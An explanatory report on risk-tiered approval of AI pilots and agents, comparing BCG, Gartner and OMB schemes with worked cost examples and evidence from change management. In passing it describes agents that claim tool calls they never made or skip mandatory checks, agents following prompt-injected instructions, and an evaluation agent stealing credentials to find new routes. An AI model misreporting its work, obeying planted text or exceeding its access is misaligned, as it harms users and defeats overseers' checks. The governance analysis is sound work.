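# Quick approval for low-risk AI pilots and deep testing for high-risk AI agents

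## What counts as a pilot, an agent and a risk tier

Risk-tiered approval is a way for an organisation to decide how much checking an AI system needs before staff or customers use it. A reviewer assigns each proposed use to a class, called a risk tier, which determines the checks. A tool that summarises meetings might need a short form and a day's wait, while software that can move money might need weeks of tests. Matching the depth of review and control to the harm a system could do is called proportional governance. Companies have had more reason to care about it since they began using AI agents, which act through other software, as well as chatbots, which only produce text. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, cites a McKinsey poll of 1,993 companies in mid-2025, in which 62% of respondents reported that their organisations were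 at least experimenting with agents.

### Pilots and agents

A pilot is a trial of an AI system, with limited users, data and duration, that an organisation runs to decide whether to adopt the system. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires federal agencies to list their AI uses by status, and its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) treats "pilot" as a separate status from pre-deployment, deployed and retired.

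The word "pilot" describes the size of a trial, not how much damage the system could do. A 2025 OMB memorandum requires minimum practices, including testing before deployment and an impact assessment, only for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. It exempts pilots if they are limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, people can opt out where possible, and the agency still applies the practices where practicable. The exemption therefore matters only for pilots of high-impact systems. A small trial limits how many people a fault reaches but does little to limit the harm to each of them. For example, a payments agent with ten test users and a live bank connection can still empty the connected account.

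In this report, an AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, such as sending messages, changing records or running code. The field has no agreed definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the inconsistency back to the 1970s and compares two current company definitions. OpenAI's covers "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's requires the language model itself to direct the process and the use of tools. A refund bot that follows a fixed script could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

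For approval, the useful distinction is whether software changes things outside itself. The US standards agency, NIST, uses it in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which covers only systems whose actions cause "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". NIST describes these systems as consisting of at least one generative model plus scaffolding, the software that gives the model tools. They run in a loop, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) breaks into gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome.

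Researchers who want to count agents need a stricter test. Staufer and colleagues include a product in their index only if it has some autonomy, handles complex goals, can write to a computer system and copes with varied tasks. A bot that only issues refunds would be excluded because its tasks aren't varied, but it could still send every customer the wrong amount. So a reviewer learns more from a list of what a product can change than from whether it counts as an agent.

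### One assistant in three versions

Take a retailer's customer-service assistant. The retailer could run all three versions below on the same underlying model.

| Version | What it may do | Who moves the money | A typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | Reads the case and writes a summary for staff | A staff member, after deciding the case | The summary omits an earlier refund |
| Drafter | Also proposes a refund | A staff member approves the draft | The draft has the wrong amount, and the approver may or may not notice |
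| Refund agent | Also issues the refund | The software | The wrong amount leaves the account |

If the summariser gives a wrong answer, the retailer loses nothing until somebody acts on it, whereas a wrong action by the refund agent causes the loss directly. Staufer and colleagues draw the same contrast between chatbots, which often do harm through people who act on their output, and agents, which can do it directly. A 2026 legal commentary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, also uses refunds as an example. It says the question an organisation has to ask changes from whether the output is acceptable to what the system may do on the organisation's behalf.

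The drafter is harder to place because "approve" can mean two things. If the staff member enters the refund into the payment system, the assistant needs no access to payments. If the assistant sends the payment once somebody clicks "yes", it has the same access as the refund agent, and the click is the only check on it. Gartner (2026), a technology research firm, puts the two arrangements in separate classes ("advise" and "act with approval"). People can also become less careful about what they approve. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) warns that people over-trust an automated system that has been reliable so far, and its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) treats a low rate of human rejections as a possible sign of rubber-stamping.

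The summariser can still do harm. It reads personal data and can expose it, and its summaries can effectively decide a case. Under OMB's memorandum, a use is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision, whether or not a person oversees it. The same summariser could qualify as high-impact in a benefits office where clerks rarely open the full file.

### What makes a failure worse

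The versions differ in action space and autonomy. Action space is the set of tools and systems an agent may use and what it may do with them. Autonomy is how far it acts without a person approving each step. An organisation can reduce either one without changing the other. For example, an agent that drafts refunds for a person to pay with a click has the same action space as the refund agent but less autonomy. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) adds that the autonomy an organisation allows is a choice about how much accountability it will accept, separate from what the system can do.

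How much harm an assistant can do depends most on its access, especially whether it can only read or can also write. The next most important factor is whether its actions can be reversed. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, whose mistakes can be fixed with a new invitation, with one that emails outsiders. It classes payments and permanent deletion as irreversible. That seems slightly too strict for refunds, since a retailer can ask for the money back and will recover some of it.

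Scale and speed together increase the loss an error can cause before anyone catches it. Suppose that a misapplied clause in the returns policy adds 40 dollars to one refund in ten. A clerk who handles 60 cases a day would cost the retailer 240 dollars before the evening check, while an agent that makes the same mistake at the same rate across 6,000 cases would cost it 24,000 dollars.

The last feature is exposure to outside text. Prompt injection means planting instructions in material an AI system reads to make it act against its user's wishes. A customer-service assistant cannot avoid this exposure because it reads messages from strangers. The effect of a planted instruction depends on the system's other features. In the summariser it distorts a summary, while in the refund agent it may move money. IMDA therefore lists access to external systems both as a factor that makes a failure worse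 and as one that makes it more likely.

A risk tier sums up all this in one class. The three versions can share a model, so the tier has to belong to the use. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) states that the tier "attaches to the deployment". A high-risk agentic system is an agent whose errors or misuse could cause serious or irreversible harm, though laws often use "high-risk" in narrower senses. If the retailer gives its approved summariser a payment tool, the old tier no longer describes the system. Such a change is a reassessment trigger, which sends the system back for review.

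Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's case studies, sorted its internal IT requests into three tiers by scoring each type on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles password resets and similar requests, 60% of the total, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. The case study reports 121,000 dollars a year in saved licence fees and gives no error rate for any tier, so it illustrates the method but doesn't test it. Because the tiers apply to tasks rather than systems, one agent works under several sets of rules.

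### Validation, red-teaming and auditability

When a use falls in a demanding tier, the reviewer needs several kinds of evidence, which are easily confused. Validation gathers evidence that a system does its intended job reliably under the conditions of use. For the refund agent, that could mean running it on a large batch of past cases and comparing its refunds with what the policy allows. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail or cause harm. One common result is an attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. A system is auditable if someone other than the operator can establish from records what it did, on whose authority and why.

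Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing another. Most past customers wrote honest messages, so a perfect score on their cases doesn't show how the agent would handle a message written to mislead it. An agent that resists every hostile message may still apply last year's returns policy to ordinary customers. One that does well on both tests may log only the sum and date of a refund, not which policy applied or who set the payment limit. An agent that keeps complete records may still issue many bad refunds.

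Validation can miss failures if it checks only an agent's final answers. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) lists cases where an agent reports using a tool it never called, or skips a mandatory step and still produces a plausible answer. For example, an agent could refund the right amount without running the fraud check.

IMDA describes a trial in which Google and Singaporean government agencies tested agents that operate a computer as a person would. One agent, which helped citizens apply for social assistance, often included personal details that the application did not need. This was a validation failure and involved no attacker. In a separate use, an agent that had to converse with outside chatbots sometimes followed planted instructions to visit arbitrary web addresses. The social assistance agent's logged reasoning helped testers see why it included the extra details, though IMDA cautions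 elsewhere that such reasoning may not faithfully explain an agent's actions.

According to *Auditable Agents* (2026), records must let an auditor determine what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence can be trusted. A gap in any one of these leaves the verdict incomplete or unreliable. Records matter all the more because, as *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) points out, simulation and red-teaming cannot cover every situation an agent will meet in open use.

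### The two errors of review

Any review can hold back a harmless use of AI or let through a dangerous one. The retailer makes the first error if the summariser waits three months for full security testing. Staff who want summaries may then paste customer cases into a public chatbot, which is an example of shadow AI, the use of AI tools without the organisation's approval. The retailer makes the second error if it lets the refund agent go live after completing only the summariser's short form. Gartner blames uniform controls for both errors. The second is easier to notice, because a bad approval produces an incident, usually traceable to whoever signed it off, while a needless delay leaves almost no evidence.

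The greater the possible harm, the lower the chance of danger must be to justify immediate approval. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed use is dangerous, *H* the harm if it goes live unreviewed and *D* the cost of delaying a harmless use. If review catches every danger and the reviewers' time is ignored, immediate approval costs *pH* on average and review costs (1 − *p*)*D*. Immediate approval is therefore cheaper when *p* is below *D*/(*D* + *H*). With a delay cost of 5,000 dollars and a possible harm of 20,000 dollars, that limit is 20%. With a possible harm of 5 million dollars, it falls to about 0.1%. These figures are invented, and real reviews can miss dangers. In practice, somebody has to estimate *p* and *H* on the day of the request, often for a system that nobody in the organization has used.

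### Deployer and developer

The deployer is the organisation that uses a system, and the developer is the organisation that builds it. Several companies often share the work of building an agent. One may train the model, another may supply the platform and a third may run the tools. A retailer that assembles its own assistant on a bought-in model is both a deployer and part developer.

A model's developer and the retailer that deploys it can each test things the other cannot. The developer can examine the model's training and attack it at length before release, but has never seen the retailer's returns policy or old payment system. The retailer knows both and receives the complaints when refunds go wrong, but cannot look inside the model. Staufer and colleagues found the same split in HubSpot's agent builder, where HubSpot cannot anticipate every use and the business customer cannot inspect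 the model's behaviour. Under OMB's memorandum, agencies that cannot inspect a model can query the service and observe the outputs, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results.

The deployer could rely on the developer's own tests if it could see them. Of the 30 agents in the index, 25 had no published internal safety results and 23 had no published information on outside testing. Only four had a system card (a developer's safety report) on the agent itself rather than the model it runs on. The index covers public documents up to the end of 2025, and a large customer may get more under contract. Even so, in January 2026 NIST was asking what documentation from model developers would help the companies that build on their work.

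### Four views of approval

People who accept these definitions still disagree about how to use them. Some would sort systems by consequence, with quick approval where a failure would do little harm and deep testing where it could do serious or irreversible harm. Others would check everything strictly, the summariser as fully as the refund agent, because they think nobody can reliably tell in advance which uses will stay harmless. A third group would put systems to work early and correct them from experience, because they think waiting is worse than most failures. A fourth would control each action, so that a rule or a person allows or blocks every refund, whatever tier the assistant is in.

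## The case for quick approval of low-risk uses and deep review of risky agents

People who favour sorting AI proposals by risk start from a shortage of reviewers. Mills, Bickford and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *AI Risk Management Needs a Better Model*, written for the consulting firm BCG. They write that companies designed their review processes for a few centrally managed models, but many now have hundreds of AI systems and tools, and product teams, engineers and front-line staff keep adding more. If every proposal goes through the same process, lawyers and security engineers spend time on a meeting summariser that they should spend on a payments agent. Bain, another consulting firm, also describes risk and control departments as short of resources.

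Mills and colleagues say that slow reviews also frustrate teams, who then abandon good ideas or go around the reviewers, which creates shadow AI. A use that no reviewer has seen gets no checks, so being strict with harmless requests can leave a company less safe overall. Hurley, in *How to actually build an effective AI approval workflow*, quotes Dave Shanker, who runs a consulting firm and wants staff to get a first response within 48 hours so that nobody decides "I'm going to go and do this myself."

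Supporters expect that sorting AI uses by risk will free reviewers for the risky agents and give everyone else a faster answer. But a company could shrink its review team instead of spending the freed time on risky agents, and then the deep reviews would be no deeper than before.

### What sorting does to reviewers' time

An imaginary company receives 200 requests a year. The effort figures below are invented, but the proportions between the classes roughly follow BCG's estimates.

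| Approach | Requests | Reviewer-days each | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same review for everything | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Sorted: quick check | 150 | 0.25 | 37.5 |
| Sorted: short review | 34 | 2 | 68 |
| Sorted: deep review | 16 | 20 | 320 |
| Sorted, in total | 200 | | 425.5 |

Sorting proposals by risk cuts the company's total review time from 1,000 days to about 426, while the 16 riskiest proposals get four times as much review time. If the company still spent all 1,000 days, it could spend nearly 56 on each of those 16.

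The saving depends mostly on how many requests need deep review. Each request that moves from the quick check to deep review adds almost 20 days. The total rises to about 700 days with 30 deep reviews, or 15% of requests, and to 998 days with 45, which eliminates the saving. Sorting therefore helps a company a lot if its staff mostly want summarisers, but only a little if they mostly want agents with write access to important systems.

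Saving reviewer time carries a risk, because 150 uses go live after about two hours of review each. If three of them are dangerous, the five days each would have had under uniform review might have been enough to find the problem. Whether the saving is worth the risk depends on how often the sorting puts a dangerous use in the quick class, which can't be calculated from reviewer-days.

Reviewer-days also differ from waiting time. Mohapatra (2026), writing for Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software, says that when a review takes six weeks, the decision itself seldom causes the delay. Finding a time when five people can meet may take a week, and security questionnaires that largely repeat each other may take longer. If that's typical, a company could shorten the wait by merging its forms, without sorting projects by risk, but it would still give the summariser and the payments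 agent the same attention.

### BCG's four classes

Mills and colleagues propose that a team wanting to use an AI system first fill out a short online form, with each question tied to a particular risk. Software then routes the request according to how bad the impact would be if something went wrong, whether the company has seen a similar use before, and whether it already has safeguards for it.

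| Class | What belongs in it | Time | Share of requests | BCG's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-service | Common uses with low risk | Hours | "Could conceivably" be at least 75% | An assistant that summarises internal meetings and drafts follow-up emails for the organiser to send |
| Trust but verify | Higher but well-understood risks with proven safeguards | Days | Up to 20% | An approved customer-service chatbot, extended to a new product line and to drafting call summaries |
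| Strategic review | High risks, or risks new to the organisation | Not stated | 5% to 15% | An assistant that drafts credit memos for small-business loans |
| Prohibited | Risks the organisation will not accept | Not applicable | Not stated | An agent that changes customer accounts or starts transactions without human approval |

A self-service team can start without approval, as long as it follows the company's standard practices. The company records the project in an inventory so that it can find every affected system if a model turns out to have a vulnerability. For "trust but verify" requests, reviewers look mainly at what has changed since they approved a similar use. A strategic review needs a group from several departments to identify the technical, legal, business and security risks and decide how to reduce them to an acceptable level. For the credit assistant, the group would have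 to test the system thoroughly, document it, show how it protects customer data and decide how to handle harmful recommendations.

The company also keeps a playbook of safeguards that worked, for later teams to reuse. Mills and colleagues expect strategic reviews to be more common at first and to decline as the playbook grows. A request's class therefore depends partly on the company's past experience. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time, since they would learn little from the tenth chatbot of the same design. It is a weaker measure of danger, because the tenth payments agent can lose as much money as the first. The procedure relies on proven safeguards still working in the new setting, and reviewers have only days to check that.

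It also relies on people answering the form honestly and competently. The people who fill it in want the project approved, and in the self-service class nobody has to read their answers before the system goes live.

### Gartner's four levels

Gartner sorts agents by autonomy, and its controls accumulate from one level to the next.

An "observe" agent can only read from defined data sources, and only the person who asked sees its output. Summarising documents and explaining code are typical uses. Gartner recommends user authentication, limits on data access, usage logs, and basic functional and security tests.

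An "advise" agent drafts or recommends, and people review its output and carry out any action by hand. It still cannot write to any system. Gartner worries that people will anchor on a draft and trust it too readily, so at this level it adds tests for accuracy and invented content, field-specific quality checks, and training on how far to rely on the output.

An agent that acts with approval can write data, send messages or change settings, but only after a person agrees to each action. For these agents, Gartner wants strong security testing, a clear approval process with an audit trail, and a plan for incidents involving the agent. It also warns that tired or hurried approvers can create a false sense of safety.

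At the top level, an agent acts autonomously within set limits while people review exceptions, logs and overall results. Gartner adds continuous monitoring, enforced limits, rapid rollback, a clear owner for the agent's behaviour and circuit breakers, which stop the agent automatically when it crosses a threshold. Most of these controls have to run for as long as the agent does, so a company that wants such an agent needs engineers to build and maintain the controls as well as reviewers to decide whether to approve the agent.

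### Where the two schemes disagree

BCG's meeting assistant and credit assistant both only draft, so both would be "advise" agents on Gartner's scale. Mills and colleagues, however, put the meeting assistant in their fastest class and the credit assistant in the slowest class that still permits use. Gartner's field-specific quality checks would presumably be harder for credit than for emails, but its levels don't separate the two. A company using those levels would also need a measure of consequence, such as reversibility, which Singapore's framework considers.

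Mills and colleagues say the autonomous agent in their prohibited example creates an unacceptable risk for most organisations, while Gartner would allow an equally autonomous agent under its strictest controls.

Part of this gap comes from the details of BCG's example. The agent also uses a newly adopted model and outside data, and Mills and colleagues mention a lack of effective safeguards. An agent with a familiar model, internal data and well-tested limits might go to strategic review instead. BCG does not oppose autonomous agents in general. Its *When AI Acts Alone* (2025) gives advice on managing them and cites a survey, run with *MIT Sloan Management Review*, in which 10% of companies allowed agents to make decisions and 35% were expected to do so three years later. The report's advice to executives begins with whether they need an agent.

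BCG and Gartner still disagree about where to start with an unfamiliar agent that moves money. BCG would prohibit it until the company has safeguards that work, while Gartner would let a company run it with the right controls. The problem with BCG's position is that a company that prohibits such agents gets no experience with them and so has no way to prove its safeguards work.

Srivastava (2026) suggests a way around this problem in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, arguing that reviewers should judge a use at a particular scope, meaning its authority, limits, volume and human supervision. Srivastava applies this to three versions of a refund assistant much like the retailer's. The version that only recommends refunds may run a live pilot and then expand. The version that needs approval for each refund may also run a live pilot, but cannot expand to the proposed 200-dollar limit and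 1,644 cases a day, so Srivastava recommends redesigning it. The autonomous version may run only in shadow mode (unrelated to shadow AI), in which it processes real cases but its decisions have no effect. A 15,000-dollar shadow run would measure how often the agent is wrong, which could justify a supervised live pilot later, though it would not show whether the agent is worth having.

That seems a better answer to BCG's hard case than a permanent ban, but it is still only a design. Srivastava's refund cases use synthetic data, and the thresholds that produce these verdicts are the author's own and have not been tested in the field.

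### Reviewers after approval

Srivastava's calculations also show a limit of the capacity argument. Sorting saves reviewers time during approval, but people may have to keep checking an approved agent's work.

Suppose a company pays *N* refunds a year, a share *q* = 1% of them are unsafe, each unsafe refund that gets through costs *l* = 200 dollars, and the company will tolerate a loss of *A* = 300,000 dollars a year. It must then stop at least 1 − *A*/(*Nql*) of the unsafe refunds before payment. At 300 refunds a day, the expected loss without any checks is 219,000 dollars, so the company needs none to stay within its limit. At 1,644 refunds a day, the expected loss is about 1.2 million dollars, and it must stop 75% of the unsafe refunds.

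The company's reviewers can check 600 refunds a day and catch 85% of the unsafe ones they check. At 1,644 refunds a day, they would stop only 0.85 × 600/1,644, or about 31%, of the unsafe refunds. With that team, the company can process about 920 refunds a day before it exceeds its limit. To process 1,644 within the limit, it would need 1,451 reviews a day. A successful pilot at 300 refunds a day would not have revealed this shortfall.

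Having a person approve every refund does not help much either. In Srivastava's scenario, the average saving on a refund falls to 2 dollars when a person has to review it. The review costs 1.80 dollars and the remaining errors cost 0.30, so the company loses 10 cents on each refund it automates. It would come out ahead if a review cost less than 1.70 dollars. An agent at Gartner's "act with approval" level could therefore be safe enough and still not be worth running.

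In the scenario, automated checks that send only suspicious refunds to people yield a net value of about $2 million a year, the highest of any design Srivastava compares, but the expected loss is 11% over the limit. Capping volume at 1,400 cases a day would bring the loss within the limit, though Srivastava would still want a live test of the checks at that volume before accepting the result.

### What firms that sort have published

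The figures in the BCG and Gartner schemes don't measure the effect of sorting. BCG's shares are estimates, and Mills and colleagues cite no company records to support them. Gartner predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps found only after incidents in live use, but its press release gives no method. Even if the prediction comes true, it will support sorting only if companies with uniform rules demote or decommission agents more often than companies with tiers. Both firms also sell advice on these problems, so they have a commercial interest in persuading companies that their current processes are failing.

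*Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI*, by van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet, describes a global financial company that rated AI proposals by risk but was still slow to approve them. The paper draws on interviews with 17 leaders at the company, which it calls FinCo. Regional committees considered low- and medium-risk proposals once a month, and a corporate committee considered high-risk ones once a quarter. A low-risk agent prototype that involved no sensitive data took six months to get approval. Employees needed permission from the legal team and a committee even to use FinGPT, an internal tool that FinCo had built for safe experiments. Teams went back to unapproved tools, and this shadow AI spread more widely than before.

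FinCo's rating decided which committee would consider a proposal, but even a harmless proposal had to go through committee. A request that arrives at a random time waits about two weeks on average for a monthly meeting, even with no queue, and any unanswered question may add another month. BCG's self-service class avoids this delay because it requires no meeting. The FinCo case is therefore evidence against FinCo's way of sorting proposals, and some evidence for a class that needs no committee.

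Van der Meulen and colleagues describe another highly regulated organisation that had such a class. Its low-risk teams went ahead with approved tools, mid-tier teams used self-service platforms with built-in controls, and only high-risk proposals got full committee oversight. Staff used simple intake forms to route proposals without a meeting, and periodically checked whether each project's risk had changed. The briefing gives no approval times or incident rates for this organisation, but it recommends that companies track time-to-decision alongside incidents, which would provide that evidence. Member companies, including large banks and insurers, fund the MIT research centre that published the briefing.

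Grant Thornton's *Insurer streamlines AI governance to manage risk and spur innovation* gives a rare before-and-after figure for AI review times at an unnamed insurer. The insurer had a backlog of about 300 AI requests and relied on free-form questionnaires. Grant Thornton, an accounting and consulting firm, redesigned the intake form to match the insurer's risk framework and helped work through the cases. The average time to close a review fell from more than 30 business days to between 10 and 15.

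That is a real improvement, but it's hard to credit it to sorting. The consultants also worked through more than 100 of the waiting cases themselves, which would have shortened the queue anyway. The case study gives only an average, so it's unclear whether low-risk requests moved faster than the rest, and it includes no information about incidents. The new average is also slow by the standards of the people Hurley interviewed. One of them, the consultant Thiago Ferreira, would decide low-risk requests within a couple of business days and finish full reviews within two weeks.

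Meta sorts on a much larger scale. Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, says in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that the company conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. These cover its products in general, not only AI projects. In most cases an AI system does a first review, and experts check its accuracy and concentrate on novel and high-impact cases. Protti says the results are clear but publishes no approval times or incident rates.

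Outside accounts are less favourable. In May 2025 the US broadcaster NPR reported on internal Meta documents. *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, published by the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, says they showed a plan to automate 90% of the company's assessment work. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* describes a slide that promised product teams an "instant decision", and quotes a former executive who thought that "less rigorous scrutiny" would create higher risks. Meta said in the NPR report, carried by the radio station WYSU (2025), that it was automating only "low-risk decisions". Its deputy chief privacy officer later told the IAPP that AI was not making risk decisions at all. Meta has incident rates from before and after the change, which would do much to settle the dispute.

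### Comparisons with numbers

In a software experiment on 537 tasks, *Beyond Autonomy* (2026) compares a system that adjusts its checks to the risk of each task with a version that applies full checks to every task.

| Result | Tiered checks | Full checks on everything |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed successfully | 88.9% | 85.2% |
| High-risk operations that escaped review | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Cost per task | 0.041 dollars | 0.098 dollars |

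Tiering cut cost by 58% and delay by 47%. Full checking had a lower success rate because the extra steps made simple tasks time out or interrupted the user needlessly. A single agent with no such governance let 12.8% of high-risk operations through without review.

The safety result is weaker than the cost result. The uncertainty around the 0.5% runs from 0.1% to 1.2%, so the experiment shows roughly equal safety but cannot show that tiering is safer. It also counts operations that escaped review rather than harm. The researchers built the tiered system that won, and its checks run on each task by computer, where a few more cost cents. A committee of lawyers might not show the same pattern.

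*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) analyses 480 AI incidents. Non-compliance with governance requirements varied between categories of risk, so the paper recommends tiers, with continuous monitoring and quarterly outside audits for safety failures and discrimination. But the data include only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show that organisations with tiers have fewer incidents. The paper's clearest finding is that compliance was far better in the 24 incidents that organisations were monitoring internally, which supports monitoring more than it supports tiers.

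### Evidence from software changes

In ordinary software, where the debate over approval is much older, many companies require a committee called a change advisory board to agree before engineers alter a live system. *Streamlining change approval*, from the software delivery research programme DORA, reports 2019 findings that such outside approval slowed delivery, with no evidence that more formal review was associated with fewer failed changes. Slow approval also led teams to release larger batches less often, which was associated with more failures. DORA lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake, because reviewers then have no time for the ones that need close attention. Forrester's *The New Change Management* likewise found no correlation between sending every change to a board and better availability or failure rates.

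These results support the complaint about uniform review, but they give less support to deep review of risky systems. According to *Chapter 7*, a set of study notes on the 2018 book *Accelerate*, requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no significant correlation with software delivery performance. Teams that used peer review, or had no approval process, performed better. If outside reviewers don't make software more stable, they may not make agents safer either.

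Supporters of deep review can reasonably reply that a change board mostly reads about a change and votes, often with little knowledge of the system, whereas BCG's strategic review is supposed to test the system itself. Engineers can also reverse many software changes within minutes, while a payment to a stranger may be impossible to recover. DORA itself recommends replacing distant approval with continuous automated testing and monitoring. All of this research is also correlational, so troubled companies may have added boards because their systems were already failing.

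Firms can identify technology changes that are more likely to cause incidents, but most incidents can still come from other changes. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined technology changes that financial firms made in 2019. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that 1.6% of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of those that firms classed as major. But major changes accounted for only about 2,600 of the 13,767 incidents. These figures imply that major changes were roughly 8% of all changes and caused 19% of incidents, so about four in five incidents came from changes that firms had not classed as major.

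Those incidents may have been milder, since a count treats a brief outage the same as a lost day of payments. An AI portfolio would probably look similar, because a class with three-quarters of the uses can easily produce most of the failures even if each use is fairly safe. A company that approves such uses in hours still needs to know when they fail, and BCG's inventory only records that they exist.

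The same review raises a doubt about how rigorously firms review the top class. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that change boards approved more than 90% of the major changes the regulator reviewed, and that some firms' boards had not rejected a single one. FCA's *Implementing technology change* adds that firms still relied heavily on manual testing. Approval rates may be high because teams fix or withdraw weak proposals before the board meets. To find out whether that is the reason, a company would have to record what its deep reviews changed in each system, as well as how many systems they approved.

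## The rival cases for strict checks on everything and for adoption first

People who distrust sorting AI uses by risk, and would give every use the same full review, can cite the FCA's figures on changes that firms had not classed as major. Others distrust the review more than the AI systems and would adopt AI first.

Few people seem to argue in print for full review of everything, but some organisations come close to it in practice. The US Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, paused its use of AI while it revised its policies. GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, found the pause still in effect in April 2026, except for seven pilot or pre-pilot projects. Most arguments for strictness come from people who would accept some sorting by risk, including scholars who study how regulators do it.

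### Teams can understate risk

A team that wants a quick answer has a reason to describe its project as harmless, and in a scheme like BCG's the team fills in the form. Black and Baldwin (2012), in *When risk-based regulation aims low*, describe similar pressures inside regulators. An official who doesn't want to intervene can lower a site's rating, and an agency may limit the number of risks it rates "high" to what its staff can handle. Ratings can also rise, for example when a division wants a bigger budget. Black and Baldwin conclude that telling low risks from high ones is "an art rather than a science". In their account, "low risk" means that the organisation gives the matter low priority, not that the matter is safe.

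OMB gave US federal agencies until 3 April 2026 to apply a set of minimum practices to every high-impact AI use or stop it. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, a news report based on inquiries to 28 agencies, the Environmental Protection Agency relabelled a records management system as not high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same with two Microsoft Copilot tools at one of its laboratories. This exempted the systems from the practices.

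The new labels may be right, though their timing looks bad. An office assistant such as Copilot for Microsoft 365 is rarely the main basis for a decision about someone's rights. Copilot Studio is harder to classify, because staff can build their own agents with it and the risk depends on what they build.

FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the SBA's inspector general and its managers disagreed about whether a model for detecting fraud in pandemic loans met the definition of a high-impact use. The agency had piloted the model and left the pilot out of its public inventory. The inspector general believed the use was high-impact. Managers said it was not, although the model might flag people's loans as fraudulent. OMB's list of uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact includes detecting fraudulent use of government services, so the inspector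 general seems to have the better reading. Managers could still answer that investigators, not the model, decide whether a borrower committed fraud.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies that most uses of AI in hiring, including evaluating applicants, are not high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) quotes OPM's reasoning that an AI output generally isn't a principal basis for a decision if an official "independently reviews supporting data, evaluates the decisional logic" and then adopts the AI's work. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that "a tool can have a really significant impact on an outcome" and still escape the minimum practices.

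OPM added that human oversight alone doesn't exempt a use, and that the official's own review has to justify the decision. The tier therefore depends on how thoroughly busy officials read, and nobody has observed that when the agency does the sorting. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts (FedScoop, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wasn't talking about hiring, but if personnel offices are as short of staff, some officials will probably approve the AI's ranking without the independent review that justified the lighter tier.

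### Small harms add up

A regulator's risk ratings depend on how it groups cases before scoring them. Black and Baldwin give the example of a farm that washes a little effluent into a river when it cleans its milking parlour. A regulator that rates each farm separately will rate this one, and thousands like it, as very low risk. If it rates the activity as a whole, their combined effluent is a huge risk.

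Many AI tools also share a model, so one fault can affect them all at once. Suppose a company has 150 uses in its quick class, each with a 1% chance a year of a fault that costs 100,000 dollars. The expected loss is 150,000 dollars a year. If the faults are independent, the company will typically have one or two a year and can budget for them. If all 150 uses run on one model and the fault lies in the model, the company will have no faults in 99 years out of 100 and will lose 15 million dollars in the remaining year. The expected loss and the intake form for each use are the same in both cases.

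Black and Baldwin also separate risks that are low in themselves from "net" low risks, which are low only because somebody manages them well. They then ask whether either kind is likely to change or accumulate before the regulator next checks. The resulting four types apply fairly easily to AI tools, though the examples here are invented.

| Type of low risk | What keeps it low | Example |
|---|---|---|
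| Inherent and stable | The tool cannot do serious harm | A tool that suggests titles for internal slides |
| Net and stable | Reliable controls | A refund drafter with a small, steady caseload that staff check closely |
| Inherent, but may change or accumulate | Small numbers or narrow use | A meeting summariser that hundreds of teams start using for personnel meetings |
| Net, but may change or accumulate | Controls that could weaken | The refund drafter after its caseload triples and the staff stays the same size |

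A form that asks only how much harm a tool could do today might put all four in the quick class. The refund drafter whose caseload triples is the most worrying, because its risk can rise without anyone changing the software.

### Low-risk tools share access with important systems

A risk tier is based on how a team uses an AI system, but the system's account may have permissions that this use doesn't need. Suppose the retailer's summariser reads cases through an account that can also issue refunds, because an engineer created the account for another system. The team can truthfully write on its form that the summariser only reads cases, but anyone who steals the account's credentials can issue refunds.

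In the FedScoop opinion piece *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, Gleb Tsipursky, a consultant on AI adoption, argues that familiar weaknesses, including excessive privileges and long-lived credentials, become a different problem when agents can probe for them at machine speed. His example is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an agent stole credentials and found new routes as defenders cut off the old ones. That agent was taking part in a hacking evaluation, so the case shows what an attacker can do with credentials but doesn't show how often an office tool leaks them.

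Companies may also not know which agents they have. *The race to deploy an AI workforce faces one important trust gap* (Gerut, 2025) reports that Chandhu Nair of Lowe's, a US home-improvement chain, told a panel that building agents is "fairly easy" but that the company had many of them and no proper way to map them. He compared this to hiring a lot of people "without an HR function". Rakesh Jain, of the hospital group Mass General Brigham, compared a corrupted agent to an autoimmune disease because the threat comes from inside. He said nobody had been able to quantify the damage.

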